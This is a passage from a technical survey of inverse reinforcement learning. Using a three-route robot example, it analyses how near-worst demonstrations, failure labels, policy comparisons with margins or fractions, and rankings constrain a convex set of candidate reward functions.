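Because of this swap, near-worst demonstrations need very little new theory. Take any reward function $r$ with values between 0 and 1 and replace it with $1-r$, so that whatever was worth most is now worth least. A policy's occupancy probabilities add up to one at each of the $H$ steps, so

$$J^{\pi}(1-r) = H - J^{\pi}(r).$$

The lowest return under $r$ becomes the highest under $1-r$, and the suboptimality gap of $\pi$ under the mirrored reward is

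$$\Big(H - \min_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(r)\Big) - \Big(H - J^{\pi}(r)\Big) = J^{\pi}(r) - \min_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(r).$$

A policy is within $t$ of the worst under $r$ exactly when it is within $t$ of the best under $1-r$. This symmetry follows directly from Lazzati and Metelli's definitions, though they don't mention it. In the robot example, the true values (1, 0.6, 0.1) become (0, 0.4, 0.9), so route C goes from worst to best.

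Reflection maps the cube of possible rewards onto itself without changing distances or volumes, so learning that C is within 0.1 of the worst leaves 43% of the cube, as did learning that A is within 0.1 of the best. The results of Poiani and colleagues also carry over, with penalties turned into bonuses. If one demonstrator always behaves as badly as possible, a second who behaves differently but nearly as badly limits how much better the actions that the first one avoids can be. The coverage condition of Kim and colleagues, in its version for rewards between 0 and 1, carries over as well. A new near-worst demonstrator shrinks the set if the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that no earlier near-worst demonstrator visited exceeds its tolerance.

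The symmetry depends on every run lasting the same number of steps. If a crash ends a drive early and the missing steps count as zero, the mirrored reward would have to give 1 for each missing step, which breaks that rule. The symmetry also fails when rewards must sum to one. The mirror image of (1, 0, 0) is (0, 1, 1), which must be rescaled to (0, 0.5, 0.5), and no allowed reward function has (1, 0, 0) as its mirror image. Reflection also swaps good and bad demonstrations, so theorems about groups of near-optimal demonstrators don't automatically cover a mixture of the two.

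### Good and bad demonstrations inform different comparisons

Suppose the learner knows that A is within 0.1 of the best, and someone then demonstrates C, which is within 0.1 of the worst. This means C can be worth at most 0.1 more than either A or B.

| What the learner knows | $r_A - r_B$ | $r_B - r_C$ | $r_A - r_C$ | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is within 0.1 of the best | −0.1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.1 to 1 | 43% |
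| C is within 0.1 of the worst | −1 to 1 | −0.1 to 1 | −0.1 to 1 | 43% |
| Both | −0.1 to 1 | −0.1 to 1 | −0.1 to 1 | 27% |

The bad demonstration helps estimate the difference between B and C, but not the difference between A and B, which the learner was trying to estimate. A demonstration of A compares A with each of the other routes but doesn't compare those routes with one another, and the same is true of C. Ten routes form 45 pairs. The good demonstration directly constrains nine of them, and the bad one constrains another eight, since both constrain the pair A and C.

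A near-worst demonstration is useful when there are several ways to go wrong and some are much worse than others. For example, B might be entering a side room and waiting there, and C might be entering it and unplugging the charger. A good demonstrator never enters the room, so the good demonstration can't show which is worse. If A and B were the only routes, the bad demonstration would add nothing, because "A is within 0.1 of the best" and "B is within 0.1 of the worst" would be the same inequality, $r_B - r_A \le 0.1$.

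Constant rewards are consistent with both kinds of demonstration, because they make every policy both the best and the worst. Rewards that make all returns nearly equal are too, as they were with near-optimal demonstrations alone. This is why every lower limit in the table is negative, and why even the two demonstrations together can't establish that A is better than C. Ruling out constant rewards would require stating that some policy is at least a certain amount worse than the best, which can make the feasible set non-convex.

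A single policy can also come with both kinds of bound. If its return is within $t_1$ of the best and within $t_2$ of the worst, then

$$J^*(r) - \min_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(r) = \big(J^*(r) - J^{\pi}(r)\big) + \big(J^{\pi}(r) - \min_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(r)\big) \le t_1 + t_2 ,$$

so with equal tolerances the whole range of returns is at most $2t$. Route B is 0.4 below A and 0.5 above C. Someone who truthfully gives both bounds for B limits the range to 0.9, which is exactly the true range. The first bound caps $r_A - r_B$ at 0.4, as before. The second does the same job for B and C and, together with the demonstration of C, narrows $r_B - r_C$ to between −0.1 and 0.5. If both tolerances for B were instead 0.05, no choice of route could change the return by more than 0.1. A person who gives such bounds about a task they care about has probably got one of them wrong.

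### Failed, bad and worse than the expert

Most research on negative demonstrations uses behaviour labelled as failed, unsafe or undesirable. These labels are usually much weaker than a near-worst bound. In the robot example, with an expert who takes A, the labels and the bound differ as follows.

| Label | Condition | True of B? | True of C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than the expert | $J^\pi(r) \le J^A(r)$ | Yes | Yes |
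| Failed to earn a required 0.7 | $J^\pi(r) < 0.7$ | Yes | Yes |
| Bad, meaning at least 0.3 below the best | $J^\pi(r) \le J^*(r) - 0.3$ | Yes | Yes |
| Within 0.1 of the worst | $J^\pi(r) \le \min_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(r) + 0.1$ | No, it is 0.5 above | Yes |

Only the last condition compares the demonstrated route with other poor routes. If a learner hears that B failed and encodes it as near-worst, it will conclude that B is at most 0.1 better than C. The true difference is 0.5, so this constraint removes the true reward from the feasible set.

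### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

In 2011, Grollman and Billard proposed a method for learning from failed demonstrations. A person had to sort the failures into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it, according to Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, introduced what they believed was the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to use both successes and failures. They argued that failures reduce the ambiguity of the reward and are often easy to get, because people learn tasks such as driving by trial and error.

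Their method assumes that someone has labelled each demonstration as a success or a failure, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the robot's position relative to a person. It starts from a maximum-entropy method, which looks for the most random policy whose average feature counts match those of the successes. Shiarlis and colleagues add a term that favours feature counts unlike those of the failures. Each feature's weight in the learned reward is then the sum of a success weight and a failure weight, and the failure weight is

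$$w^F_k = \frac{\mu_k^{\pi} - \tilde\mu_k^{F}}{\lambda} ,$$

where $\mu_k^\pi$ is the learner's average count of feature $k$, $\tilde\mu_k^F$ is the average count in the failures, and $\lambda$ controls how much the failures matter. If the learner already does something more often than the failures did, its weight goes up. The algorithm starts with a large $\lambda$, which makes it nearly ignore the failures, and lowers it gradually to avoid oscillation.

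This rule favours behaviour that differs from the failures, whether or not the failures have low returns. If the three routes are the features, A is the success and B is the failure, then the failure weights are $(p_A,\, p_B - 1,\, p_C)/\lambda$, where $p$ is the learner's probability of taking each route. B's weight is at most zero and C's is at least zero, so the failure term favours C over B even though C is truly worse. A near-worst bound on C would instead favour B over C.

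Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. They generated the failures by optimising a second reward function, and varied how it related to the first:

- in the contrasting case, the failing agent tried to hit the obstacle;
- in the overlapping case, it tried to hit the obstacle but also to reach the target;
- in the complementary case, it tried to hit the obstacle, while the successful agent cared only about the target and showed nothing about avoidance.

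In all three cases, policies learned using the failures had higher returns under the successful agent's reward than policies learned by the standard method. In the contrasting case, the advantage remained when the successes came from 2,000 starting states and the failures from only five. The method also did better on a factory-planning problem with 512 states. There, the failing agent's reward gave positive weight to cleaning and painting one of the parts, as the true reward did, so the agent was not trying to do as badly as possible.

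The last experiment used 47 runs in which an expert drove a real telepresence robot towards a person while avoiding someone else. For safety, the 59 failures were recorded in a simulator, where the operator deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knew the true reward, so Shiarlis and colleagues fitted one reward function to each set of runs, treated these functions as the true rewards and generated new demonstrations from them. Their method again did better under the reward fitted to the expert's runs. This shows that the method can use failures from realistic data, but not that the learned reward matches what people want from a robot.

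Xie, Li and colleagues (2019) came closer to the constraint view in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They derived half-spaces (the regions on one side of a flat boundary) from optimality conditions and used them to include failed demonstrations in a Bayesian method.

### What recent methods mean by bad behaviour

Recent work has mostly kept the looser labels. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, learn a policy directly, by making its occupancy measure $d$ close to that of good demonstrations, $d^G$, and far from that of bad ones, $d^B$. They minimise

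$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^G) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^B),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Subtracting a convex function can easily ruin convexity, but here the only curved part that remains is $(1-\alpha)\sum d \log d$. The objective is therefore convex in $d$ as long as $\alpha \le 1$, meaning that the bad data count no more than the good.

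On 18 simulated control datasets, the method averaged 94.1 with bad demonstrations and 78.8 without them, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100. Two other methods that also used the bad data averaged 19.5 and 9.2, so performance depends heavily on how a method uses such data. On the locomotion tasks, the bad demonstrations were random or medium-quality runs. Even random behaviour isn't the worst possible, since a policy trained by copying a single expert run averaged −7.2 on one task. The gain is good evidence that contrasting data help imitation, but these experiments don't test bounds that assume a nearly worst demonstration.

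*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses collisions to lower the estimated value of unsafe actions but keeps them out of the data the policy imitates. The collisions already have low rewards, so the method doesn't have to infer how bad they were. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) records failures in more detail, with 124,354 robot runs across 85 tasks and a classification by type of failure, outcome and whether the robot recovered. A reward model trained on a detailed subset of these runs produced better policies on five tasks than rewards based only on task completion.

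*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses "failure" differently, to mean a pair of language-model answers that the learned reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It requires a larger margin between the answers in such pairs and proves that this shrinks the feasible set. But the proof doesn't limit the size of the reward, so any reward function that meets the ordinary margin $M$ can be multiplied by $M_{\text{fail}}/M$ to meet the larger margin $M_{\text{fail}}$. Every ranking of answers that was possible before is therefore still possible. In the experiments, though, retraining with the recovered reward cut the rate of toxic answers to about 6%, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward.

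### Who could certify near-worst behaviour?

Deliberate failures can improve a reward model more than accidental ones. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared failures a person staged by guiding a robot arm, failures staged by hand on video, scripted failures in simulation, and accidental failures by an existing robot policy. They scored each run from 0, for no real progress, to 1, for a completed task. With five runs per task from each source, the failures staged on the arm improved the reward model most, and the model trained on human videos ranked runs better than the one trained on accidental failures. Training a robot with the adapted reward models raised average success from 40% to between 60% and 73%. But training the reward model on twenty accidental runs per task made it worse than adding no data, perhaps because training also lasted longer.

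The partial scores come closer to supporting a near-worst bound than a simple "failed" label does, but even a score of 0 may not be enough. A robot that does nothing gets the lowest possible reward if the reward measures only progress. But if the reward also covers damage, a robot that smashes the cups does worse, and the idle robot may be far from the minimum.

An accidental failure is rarely near the worst possible behaviour, because the person was still trying to succeed. Suppose a driver passes twenty junctions, and the right turn at each is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one. A driver who gets three wrong may miss the destination and count as a failure, but the return is 1.5 below the best and 8.5 above the worst. This run would be more useful as a near-optimal demonstration with a tolerance of 1.5. Even a driver who flips a coin at every junction would average 5 above the worst.

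Deliberate sabotage can come much closer to the worst behaviour, but the saboteur needs the skill to ruin everything the other person values, and as much knowledge of those values as someone trying to help. A nearly worst policy is easier to identify when rewards can't be negative and someone can judge the return on that scale. A policy that earns at most $t$ in total must then be within $t$ of the worst, whatever the alternatives are. Route C earns 0.1, so a judge can tell that it is within 0.1 of the worst without looking at A or B.

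That shortcut relies on the zero point being right. Suppose there is a fourth route over a ledge, worth −9 on the robot's original scale. Rescaling all four routes to the range from 0 to 1 gives A, B and C values of 1, 0.96 and 0.91, with the ledge route at 0. C is now 0.09 below the best route and 0.91 above the worst, so a saboteur who had overlooked the ledge would have made a large but honest mistake in certifying C as nearly the worst.

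## What does it add to say that one policy earns a fraction of another's return?

Near-optimal and near-worst demonstrations both compare one policy with an end of the range of possible returns. A policy comparison instead relates two named policies to each other. In its plainest form it says that $\pi^1$ does at least as well as $\pi^2$:

$$J^{\pi^1}(r) \ge J^{\pi^2}(r), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \langle d^{\pi^1} - d^{\pi^2},\, r\rangle \ge 0 .$$

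This condition is linear in the reward, so it cuts the set of candidate rewards along a flat boundary and keeps one side.

### Preferences and margins

The person who compares two drivers need not be either of them, but does need to see enough of each. A policy comparison ranks policies by average return, whereas most preference-based methods compare single runs, which can give a different ranking. Suppose a shortcut gives a return of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, while the main road always gives 0.8. The shortcut is better on average, but it does worse in one pair of recordings out of ten. A judge who sees that pair would be right to prefer the main road's recording, but a learner that takes this preference to mean the main road has the higher average return will rule out the true reward.

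Lazzati and Metelli treat the two kinds of comparison separately. They also let each comparison come from its own environment, provided that the states, actions and horizon are the same. A comparison of driving policies on one road can therefore constrain a reward used for planning on another.

A judge who can say how much better one policy is can add a margin $m$:

$$J^{\pi^1}(r) - J^{\pi^2}(r) \ge m .$$

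Adding a margin $m$ to a comparison moves its flat boundary without tilting it. A positive margin rules out every constant reward, which neither kind of demonstration could do. A negative margin is a tolerance. With $m = -0.1$, the first policy may be up to 0.1 worse than the second. A near-optimal demonstration with tolerance $t$ is therefore a comparison with every other policy, each with margin $-t$. Lazzati and Metelli define policy comparisons without a margin, but in their experiment they add a threshold between −0.5 and 1 to each of five comparisons.

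### From a margin to a fraction

Few people could say that one driver is "0.3 better" than another, because the units of reward mean nothing to them. They might be more willing to say that one is half as good. The fractional comparison in Lazzati and Metelli's appendix has the form

$$J^{\pi^1}(r) \ge \alpha\, J^{\pi^2}(r), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \langle d^{\pi^1} - \alpha\, d^{\pi^2},\, r\rangle \ge 0 ,$$

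which, for a stated $\alpha$, is also linear in the reward. So are the "at most" and "exactly" forms, and an "exactly" statement keeps only the flat boundary itself. Both policies must be named. A comparison with whichever policy turns out to be best is a different matter, because the best return is not linear in the reward.

When returns can't be negative, "at least $\alpha$" is weaker than a preference. Any reward under which $\pi^1$ does as well as $\pi^2$ also gives it at least half of $\pi^2$'s return. What the statement does is limit how far behind $\pi^1$ can be:

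$$J^{\pi^2}(r) - J^{\pi^1}(r) \le (1-\alpha)\, J^{\pi^2}(r) .$$

It resembles a tolerance that grows with the return of $\pi^2$.

An "at most $\alpha$" statement, with $\alpha$ below 1, is stronger than a preference for $\pi^2$. If B earns at most 80% of what A earns, then A is at least as good as B, and usually better. Equivalently, A earns at least 125% of what B earns. The published form therefore leaves out "at most" statements only because it limits $\alpha$ to 1 or less, which the mathematics does not require.

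In the robot example, where the true values of the routes are 1, 0.6 and 0.1, B earns 60% of A. These are some true statements about A and B, each taken alone except where the table says otherwise:

| Statement | Possible values of $r_A - r_B$ | Share of the cube that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A is at least as good as B | 0 to 1 | 50% |
| A beats B by at least 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | 24.5% |
| B earns at least 50% of A | −1 to 0.5 | 75% |
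| B earns at most 80% of A | 0 to 1 | 40% |
| B earns between 50% and 80% of A | 0 to 0.5 | 15% |
| B earns exactly 60% of A | 0 to 0.4 | 0% (a flat slice) |

The weak-looking "at least 50%" statement caps how much better A is than B, which no demonstration of A could do. The "at most 80%" statement shows which route is better, but it can't raise the lower limit on A's lead above 0, because the lead is at least 20% of A's value and that value might be tiny.

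A single margin fixes that by setting a scale, even if it concerns another route. Suppose A is also known to beat C by at least 0.3. C can't be worth less than 0, so A is worth at least 0.3, and 20% of that is 0.06. The interval for $r_A - r_B$ becomes 0.06 to 0.5. More precise statements narrow the interval further. If B earns exactly 60% of A's return, and A beats C by at least 0.9, then A is worth between 0.9 and 1 and its lead over B is between 0.36 and 0.4.

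### Fractions need a meaningful zero

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $cH$ to every return. Multiplying every reward by a positive number $k$ multiplies every return by $k$. The two changes have opposite effects on margins and fractions:

| Change to the reward | Difference in return | Ratio of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Add $c$ everywhere | Unchanged | Becomes $(J^{\pi^1} + cH)/(J^{\pi^2} + cH)$ |
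| Multiply by $k$ | Multiplied by $k$ | Unchanged |

Temperature in degrees Celsius has the same problem. A day at 20 degrees is ten degrees warmer than a day at 10, but it isn't twice as hot, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Rescaling the robot's rewards to the range from −1 to 1 moved their zero point, which cut B from 60% of A to 20%.

If returns can be negative, a statement that one policy earns a fraction of another's return can be misleading. On the scale from −1 to 1, route C has a return of −0.8. Half of that is −0.4, which is greater than −0.8, so C does not earn "at least half" of its own return.

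Some tasks have an obvious zero. If only deliveries matter, a courier who makes 30 has done half as well as one who makes 60. "Drives half as well" is harder to interpret because zero could mean a parked car or a fatal crash. On a scale from 0 to 1, zero is the lowest possible reward, which may not be the zero the judge has in mind. Suppose A is worth 1 and a parked car is worth 0.5, but the judge treats the parked car as zero. Then "half as good as A" means halfway between the two, or 0.75, and a learner that records 0.5 has misinterpreted the judge.

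One way out is to name the zero. The judge could say that B gets a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from C to A:

$$J^{B}(r) - J^{C}(r) = \alpha\,\big(J^{A}(r) - J^{C}(r)\big), \qquad\text{or}\qquad J^{B}(r) = \alpha\, J^{A}(r) + (1-\alpha)\, J^{C}(r) .$$

Adding a constant to the reward or rescaling it doesn't affect this statement, which is still linear in the reward. The right-hand side of the second version is the return of a robot that tosses a weighted coin at the start, taking A with probability $\alpha$ and C otherwise. So the judge only has to say at what odds this gamble would be as good as B, without thinking about fractions. Decision theorists call this a standard gamble. For the robot the answer is $0.5/0.9$, or about 56%. If A also beats C by at least 0.9, then A's lead over B is between 0.4 and 0.44.

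Lazzati and Metelli don't discuss this version, but it is a policy comparison in which one policy is random. It assumes that the judge evaluates gambles by their average return. A judge who dislikes risk would ask for better odds, which would make B look more valuable than it is.

### Chains of comparisons

Margins add up, so if A beats B by at least 0.4 and B beats C by at least 0.5, then A beats C by at least 0.9. Kim and colleagues use this to show that comparisons rule out rewards that give every policy the same return. They treat each comparison between demonstrators as an arrow labelled with its margin, and prove that under every reward consistent with the comparisons, the best and worst possible returns differ by at least the sum of the margins along any chain of arrows. The proof adds up the inequalities along the chain, and the returns of the policies in the middle cancel. If each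 reward lies between 0 and 1 and the margins along a chain add up to more than $H$, at least one of them is wrong.

Fractions multiply along a chain of comparisons. If policy B earns at least a fraction $\alpha$ of A's return, and C earns at least a fraction $\beta$ of B's, then C earns at least $\alpha\beta$ of A's. The guarantee weakens quickly as the chain grows, and after five comparisons of "at least 80%", the last policy is guaranteed only about 33% of the first one's return. "At most" comparisons multiply in the same way but become more informative, because five comparisons of "at most 80%" limit the last policy to about 33% of the first one's return.

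Fractions alone never guarantee that the choice of policy matters, however long the chain. The all-zero reward satisfies every fractional statement, and so does a scaled-down copy of any reward that fits, such as (0.01, 0.006, 0.001) for the robot. Learning anything about the size of a difference therefore also requires at least one margin or some other source of scale.

### Rankings without strengths

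Research on comparisons has mostly used rankings, with neither margins nor fractions. An influential example is T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It starts with runs ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to give higher-ranked runs a larger total reward. If $R(\tau)$ is the total that the network gives to run $\tau$, then the probability that a judge ranks $\tau_j$ above $\tau_i$ is

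$$\frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}} = \sigma\big(R(\tau_j) - R(\tau_i)\big) .$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with $\sigma$ the same function as in the maximum-entropy example. It assumes that the more strongly people prefer something, the more consistently they choose it. A learner who knew that a judge prefers A to B a proportion $q$ of the time could therefore calculate an exact margin, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q = 0.6$ this is about 0.41, close to the robot's true difference of 0.4. Lazzati and Metelli include such choice frequencies in their list of feedback types. A ranking contains only one verdict per pair, so the strengths of the preferences have to come from the model.

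Even so, rankings can be very useful. Given 12 ranked runs from a partly trained player in each of eight Atari games, T-REX learned policies that beat the best run in seven of the games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. With rankings from crowd workers, who ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five games. But in Hero it scored zero, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration, and in Pong the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

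*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a judge. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, makes it act randomly more and more often, and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. It then runs T-REX on the resulting ranking. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex domains.

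A correct noise ranking can also mislead. Suppose the demonstrator always takes route B. Random actions mix in A and C, so the ranking amounts to saying that B is worth at least the average of A and C. That is true, as 0.6 is more than 0.55. But the reward that makes this ranking most likely gives B 1 and the others 0, so the learner concludes that A, the best route, is worthless. The constraint alone wouldn't have led to this mistake, because the true reward satisfies it. (A single choice is an unfavourable case for D-REX. In longer tasks, noisy runs visit many more states and there is more to learn from them.)

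Brown and colleagues also prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy. If each comparison were a random cut through the set of rewards, it would remove half of what was left on average, so seven would remove about 99%. Real comparisons aren't random, and in the robot example the judge has only three pairs of routes to compare. The full ranking of A, B and C leaves a sixth of the cube, however often the judge repeats it. To narrow it further, the judge has to compare gambles or say something about how much better one route is than another.

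### A ranking that picks the wrong route

The example in which Kim and colleagues make a ranking method fail also shows what a fraction can add. Change the robot's true rewards to 1 for A and 0 for both B and C, and require rewards to sum to one. There are four demonstrators:

- a good one, who always takes A;
- two mixed ones, who take A 5% of the time and B otherwise;
- a bad one, who always takes C.

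(The proof allows any small enough share of A for the mixed demonstrators, and 5% is small enough.) The learner hears that each of the other three did better than the bad one. All three comparisons are true. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is

$$2\log\sigma(0.05\,r_A + 0.95\,r_B - r_C) + \log\sigma(r_A - r_C) .$$

Moving reward from C to B makes both terms larger, so C gets nothing. That leaves one unit of reward to divide between A and B. Two of the three winners mostly took B, and the likelihood is highest when B gets the whole unit. The log-likelihood is −1.35 for the reward (0, 1, 0) and −1.65 for the true reward (1, 0, 0). A planner that used the learned reward would always take B and earn no true reward.

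The comparisons leave out the most important pair, the good demonstrator and a mixed one. Adding it as a constraint gives $r_A \ge 0.05\,r_A + 0.95\,r_B$, which simplifies to $r_A \ge r_B$. This rules out (0, 1, 0) but allows a tie. The likelihood is still highest when B's reward is as large as the constraint allows, which gives the tie (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the planner has no reason to choose A over B.

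Now suppose the judge says instead that the mixed demonstrator earns at most half of what the good one earns:

$$0.05\,r_A + 0.95\,r_B \le 0.5\,r_A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_B \le 0.47\,r_A .$$

The most likely reward is then about (0.68, 0.32, 0), and A is clearly best. Any stated fraction below 1 would break the tie. The true fraction is 5%, and if the judge said "at most 5%", B's reward would have to be zero and the true reward would be recovered exactly.

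A full ranking of these demonstrators would also fix the failure, without a fraction. T-REX normally learns from all pairs in a ranking, which here would include the good demonstrator beating each of the mixed ones. Adding those two comparisons to the likelihood, rather than imposing them as constraints, also gives (1, 0, 0). The failure therefore depends on which pairs the judge compared. Getting exactly (1, 0, 0) depends partly on the sum rule. If each reward can instead be anything from 0 to 1, the enlarged likelihood gives (1, 0.47, 0). This order is right, but the model, not the judge, made B worth nearly half as much as A.

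### Asking people how strongly they prefer something

Several methods ask people for the strength of a preference or try to infer it, but they work with differences in reward rather than fractions of a return. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot trajectories and a slider. The middle of the slider means no preference, and the ends, at −1 and 1, mean a strong one. In the simplest version of their model, the slider's position is

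$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{\text{the largest difference between any two trajectories}} .$$

For routes A and B this is $0.4/0.9$, or 0.44. Because it is a fraction of a difference, neither the zero point nor the unit of reward affects it. But the largest difference is unknown to the learner, and some people push the slider all the way before the difference gets that large. Wilde and colleagues combine these two unknowns into one extra number and learn it along with the reward, which keeps the conditions linear.

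If people placed the slider perfectly, the feasible set from slider answers would always lie inside the set from plain choices between the same trajectories, so the worst possible error could never be larger. Simulations with some added noise compared the slider with a three-way choice between "the first", "the second" and "about equal" in a driving task with ten features. They measured the learned reward's alignment with the true one, which is 1 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction. After 20 questions, alignment was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice when the learner chose the questions to be as informative as possible. When it chose them at random, alignment was 0.75 with the slider and 0.64 with the three-way choice.

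The results with people were more mixed. In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, a robot learned how each person wanted it to serve a drink. Slider answers led to better predictions of further slider answers, but participants didn't rate the resulting behaviour significantly higher. They found the three-way choice slightly easier and no less expressive. Their slider answers were also imprecise. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the slider's noise at 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the simulations. A person whose true answer is 0.44 could easily put the slider anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. With that much noise, treating a single answer as an "exactly" statement is risky, and a range such as "between 50% and 80%" is easier to defend.

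A coarser scale may be more realistic. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses ratings of how much better one language-model answer is than another. It trains the reward model so that the difference in reward has the right sign and a size that reflects the rating. The learner has to work out how large a margin each rating implies, because nobody specifies how many units of reward "much better" is worth.

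It may also be possible to infer the strength of a preference without asking about it. Direct questions take extra effort and assume that people can judge how strong their own preferences are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses indirect signs such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. Because some people are quicker than others, it compares response times only within groups, such as the answers of one person. It then learns a reward function in which faster answers within a group correspond to larger differences in reward.

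For the robot, suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and answers the question about B and C faster. If the faster answer does reflect a stronger preference, then

$$r_B - r_C \ge r_A - r_B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_B \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(r_A + r_C) .$$

B is at least halfway from C to A, which is equivalent to preferring B to a fair coin toss between A and C. Together with the ranking, this condition caps A's lead over B at 0.5 and cuts the remaining share of the cube from a sixth to a twelfth, without anyone giving a number. In simulations with artificial response times, Kaufmann and colleagues matched the standard Bradley–Terry method with 61% to 83% of the data. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times, so it came from the information about strength.

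## Which statements keep the set of rewards convex?

A policy comparison cuts the set of candidate rewards along a flat boundary, but a demonstration generally doesn't, because neither the best nor the worst possible return is linear in the reward. For computation, though, it is enough for the set to be convex, which means that every weighted average of two rewards in the set is also in the set.

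### Why convexity matters

Suppose the learner wants the largest value that $r_A - r_B$ can take. A typical algorithm starts from one candidate reward and makes small improvements until no small change helps. If the set of candidates is convex, the local optimum where it stops is also a global one. If some other candidate were better, the straight line to it would lie inside the set, and $r_A - r_B$ would rise steadily along that line, so a small step in that direction would help.

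This guarantee does not hold for non-convex sets. Suppose A and B are the only routes, and someone says truthfully that tossing a fair coin between them is at least 0.1 below the best. The coin toss earns the average of the two rewards, which is below the better route's reward by half their difference, so the rewards must differ by at least 0.2. The candidate rewards therefore form two separate triangles, one where A is better and one where B is. An algorithm that starts in the second triangle and moves to increase $r_A - r_B$ stops at −0.2, although the true maximum is 1.

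On a convex set, $r_A - r_B$ also takes every value between its smallest and its largest, so those two numbers determine all its possible values. In the coin-toss example, the extremes are −1 and 1, the same as with no feedback, so they don't show that the values between −0.2 and 0.2 are ruled out.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, add a concern about reproducibility. Psychologists and neuroscientists use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the rewards behind a person's or an animal's behaviour, and later analyses and experiments may rely on the estimate. If the estimate depends on where the search began, two laboratories can get different answers from the same data. Convexity guarantees that all local optima are equally good, although there may be more than one.

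### The best return is convex and the worst is concave

A function is convex if its value at an average of two points is never more than the average of its values there, and concave if it is never less. To see that the best return $J^*(r)$ is convex, mix two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and let $\pi$ be the best policy for the mixture. The return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so

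$$J^*(\lambda r + (1-\lambda) r') = \lambda J^{\pi}(r) + (1-\lambda) J^{\pi}(r') \le \lambda J^*(r) + (1-\lambda) J^*(r') .$$

The left side uses one policy for both reward functions, while the right side uses the best policy for each, which does at least as well on that function. For the robot, the best return is 1 under (1, 0, 0) and under (0, 1, 0), but only 0.5 under their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0).

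The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that the worst return, $J_{\min}(r) = \min_\pi J^\pi(r)$, is concave. The worst return is 0 under both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), but 0.5 under their average.

If a convex function is at most $c$ at two points, it is at most $c$ everywhere on the line segment between them, so an upper limit on a convex function always defines a convex set. A near-optimal demonstration puts such a limit on $J^*(r) - J^\pi(r)$, which is a convex function minus a linear one and therefore convex. A near-worst demonstration limits $J^\pi(r) - J_{\min}(r)$, which is a linear function minus a concave one and therefore also convex. Fractional comparisons with a stated $\alpha$ are linear constraints, so they define convex sets too. Lazzati and Metelli justify the near-optimal case by noting that a maximum of linear functions is convex. They state without proof that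 near-worst and fractional feedback also preserve convexity.

Any number of these statements can be combined without losing convexity. Each one defines a convex set, so if two reward functions satisfy every statement, any weighted average of them does too. The usual limits on rewards also preserve convexity, both the range from 0 to 1 and the rule that rewards sum to one. Requiring every reward function to have a smallest value of exactly 0 and a largest of exactly 1 can break it. With two routes, (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet this requirement, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), does not.

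The statements can also come from different environments. Each environment has its own occupancy measures and its own best return, but the argument above applies to each one separately, and all the resulting sets contain the same kind of reward function. Suppose a second building has the same three routes, but a robot that tries to take A ends up on C half the time, and its reward depends on the route it ends up on. Trying A then earns 0.55, just below the 0.6 for B. If someone says that trying A is within 0.1 of the best in this building, then

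$$r_B \le \tfrac{1}{2} r_A + \tfrac{1}{2} r_C + 0.1 .$$

Since $r_A - r_C$ is at most 1, this limits $r_B - r_C$ to at most 0.6. No demonstration of A in the first building could impose that limit, because A is optimal there under the rewards (1, 1, 0).

### A linear program with a ceiling and a floor

A convex set of rewards can still be hard to write down. Saying that a demonstration is near-optimal amounts to one inequality for every alternative policy. Checking the deterministic policies is enough, since a randomized policy can't beat all of them. But the grid in the portal experiment has 400 cells and five actions, so there are $5^{400}$ deterministic policies, a 280-digit number.

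Kim and colleagues avoid this list with an auxiliary vector $v$, which holds one number per state. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$. A reward function $r$ is consistent with all the near-optimal demonstrations exactly when some $v$ satisfies

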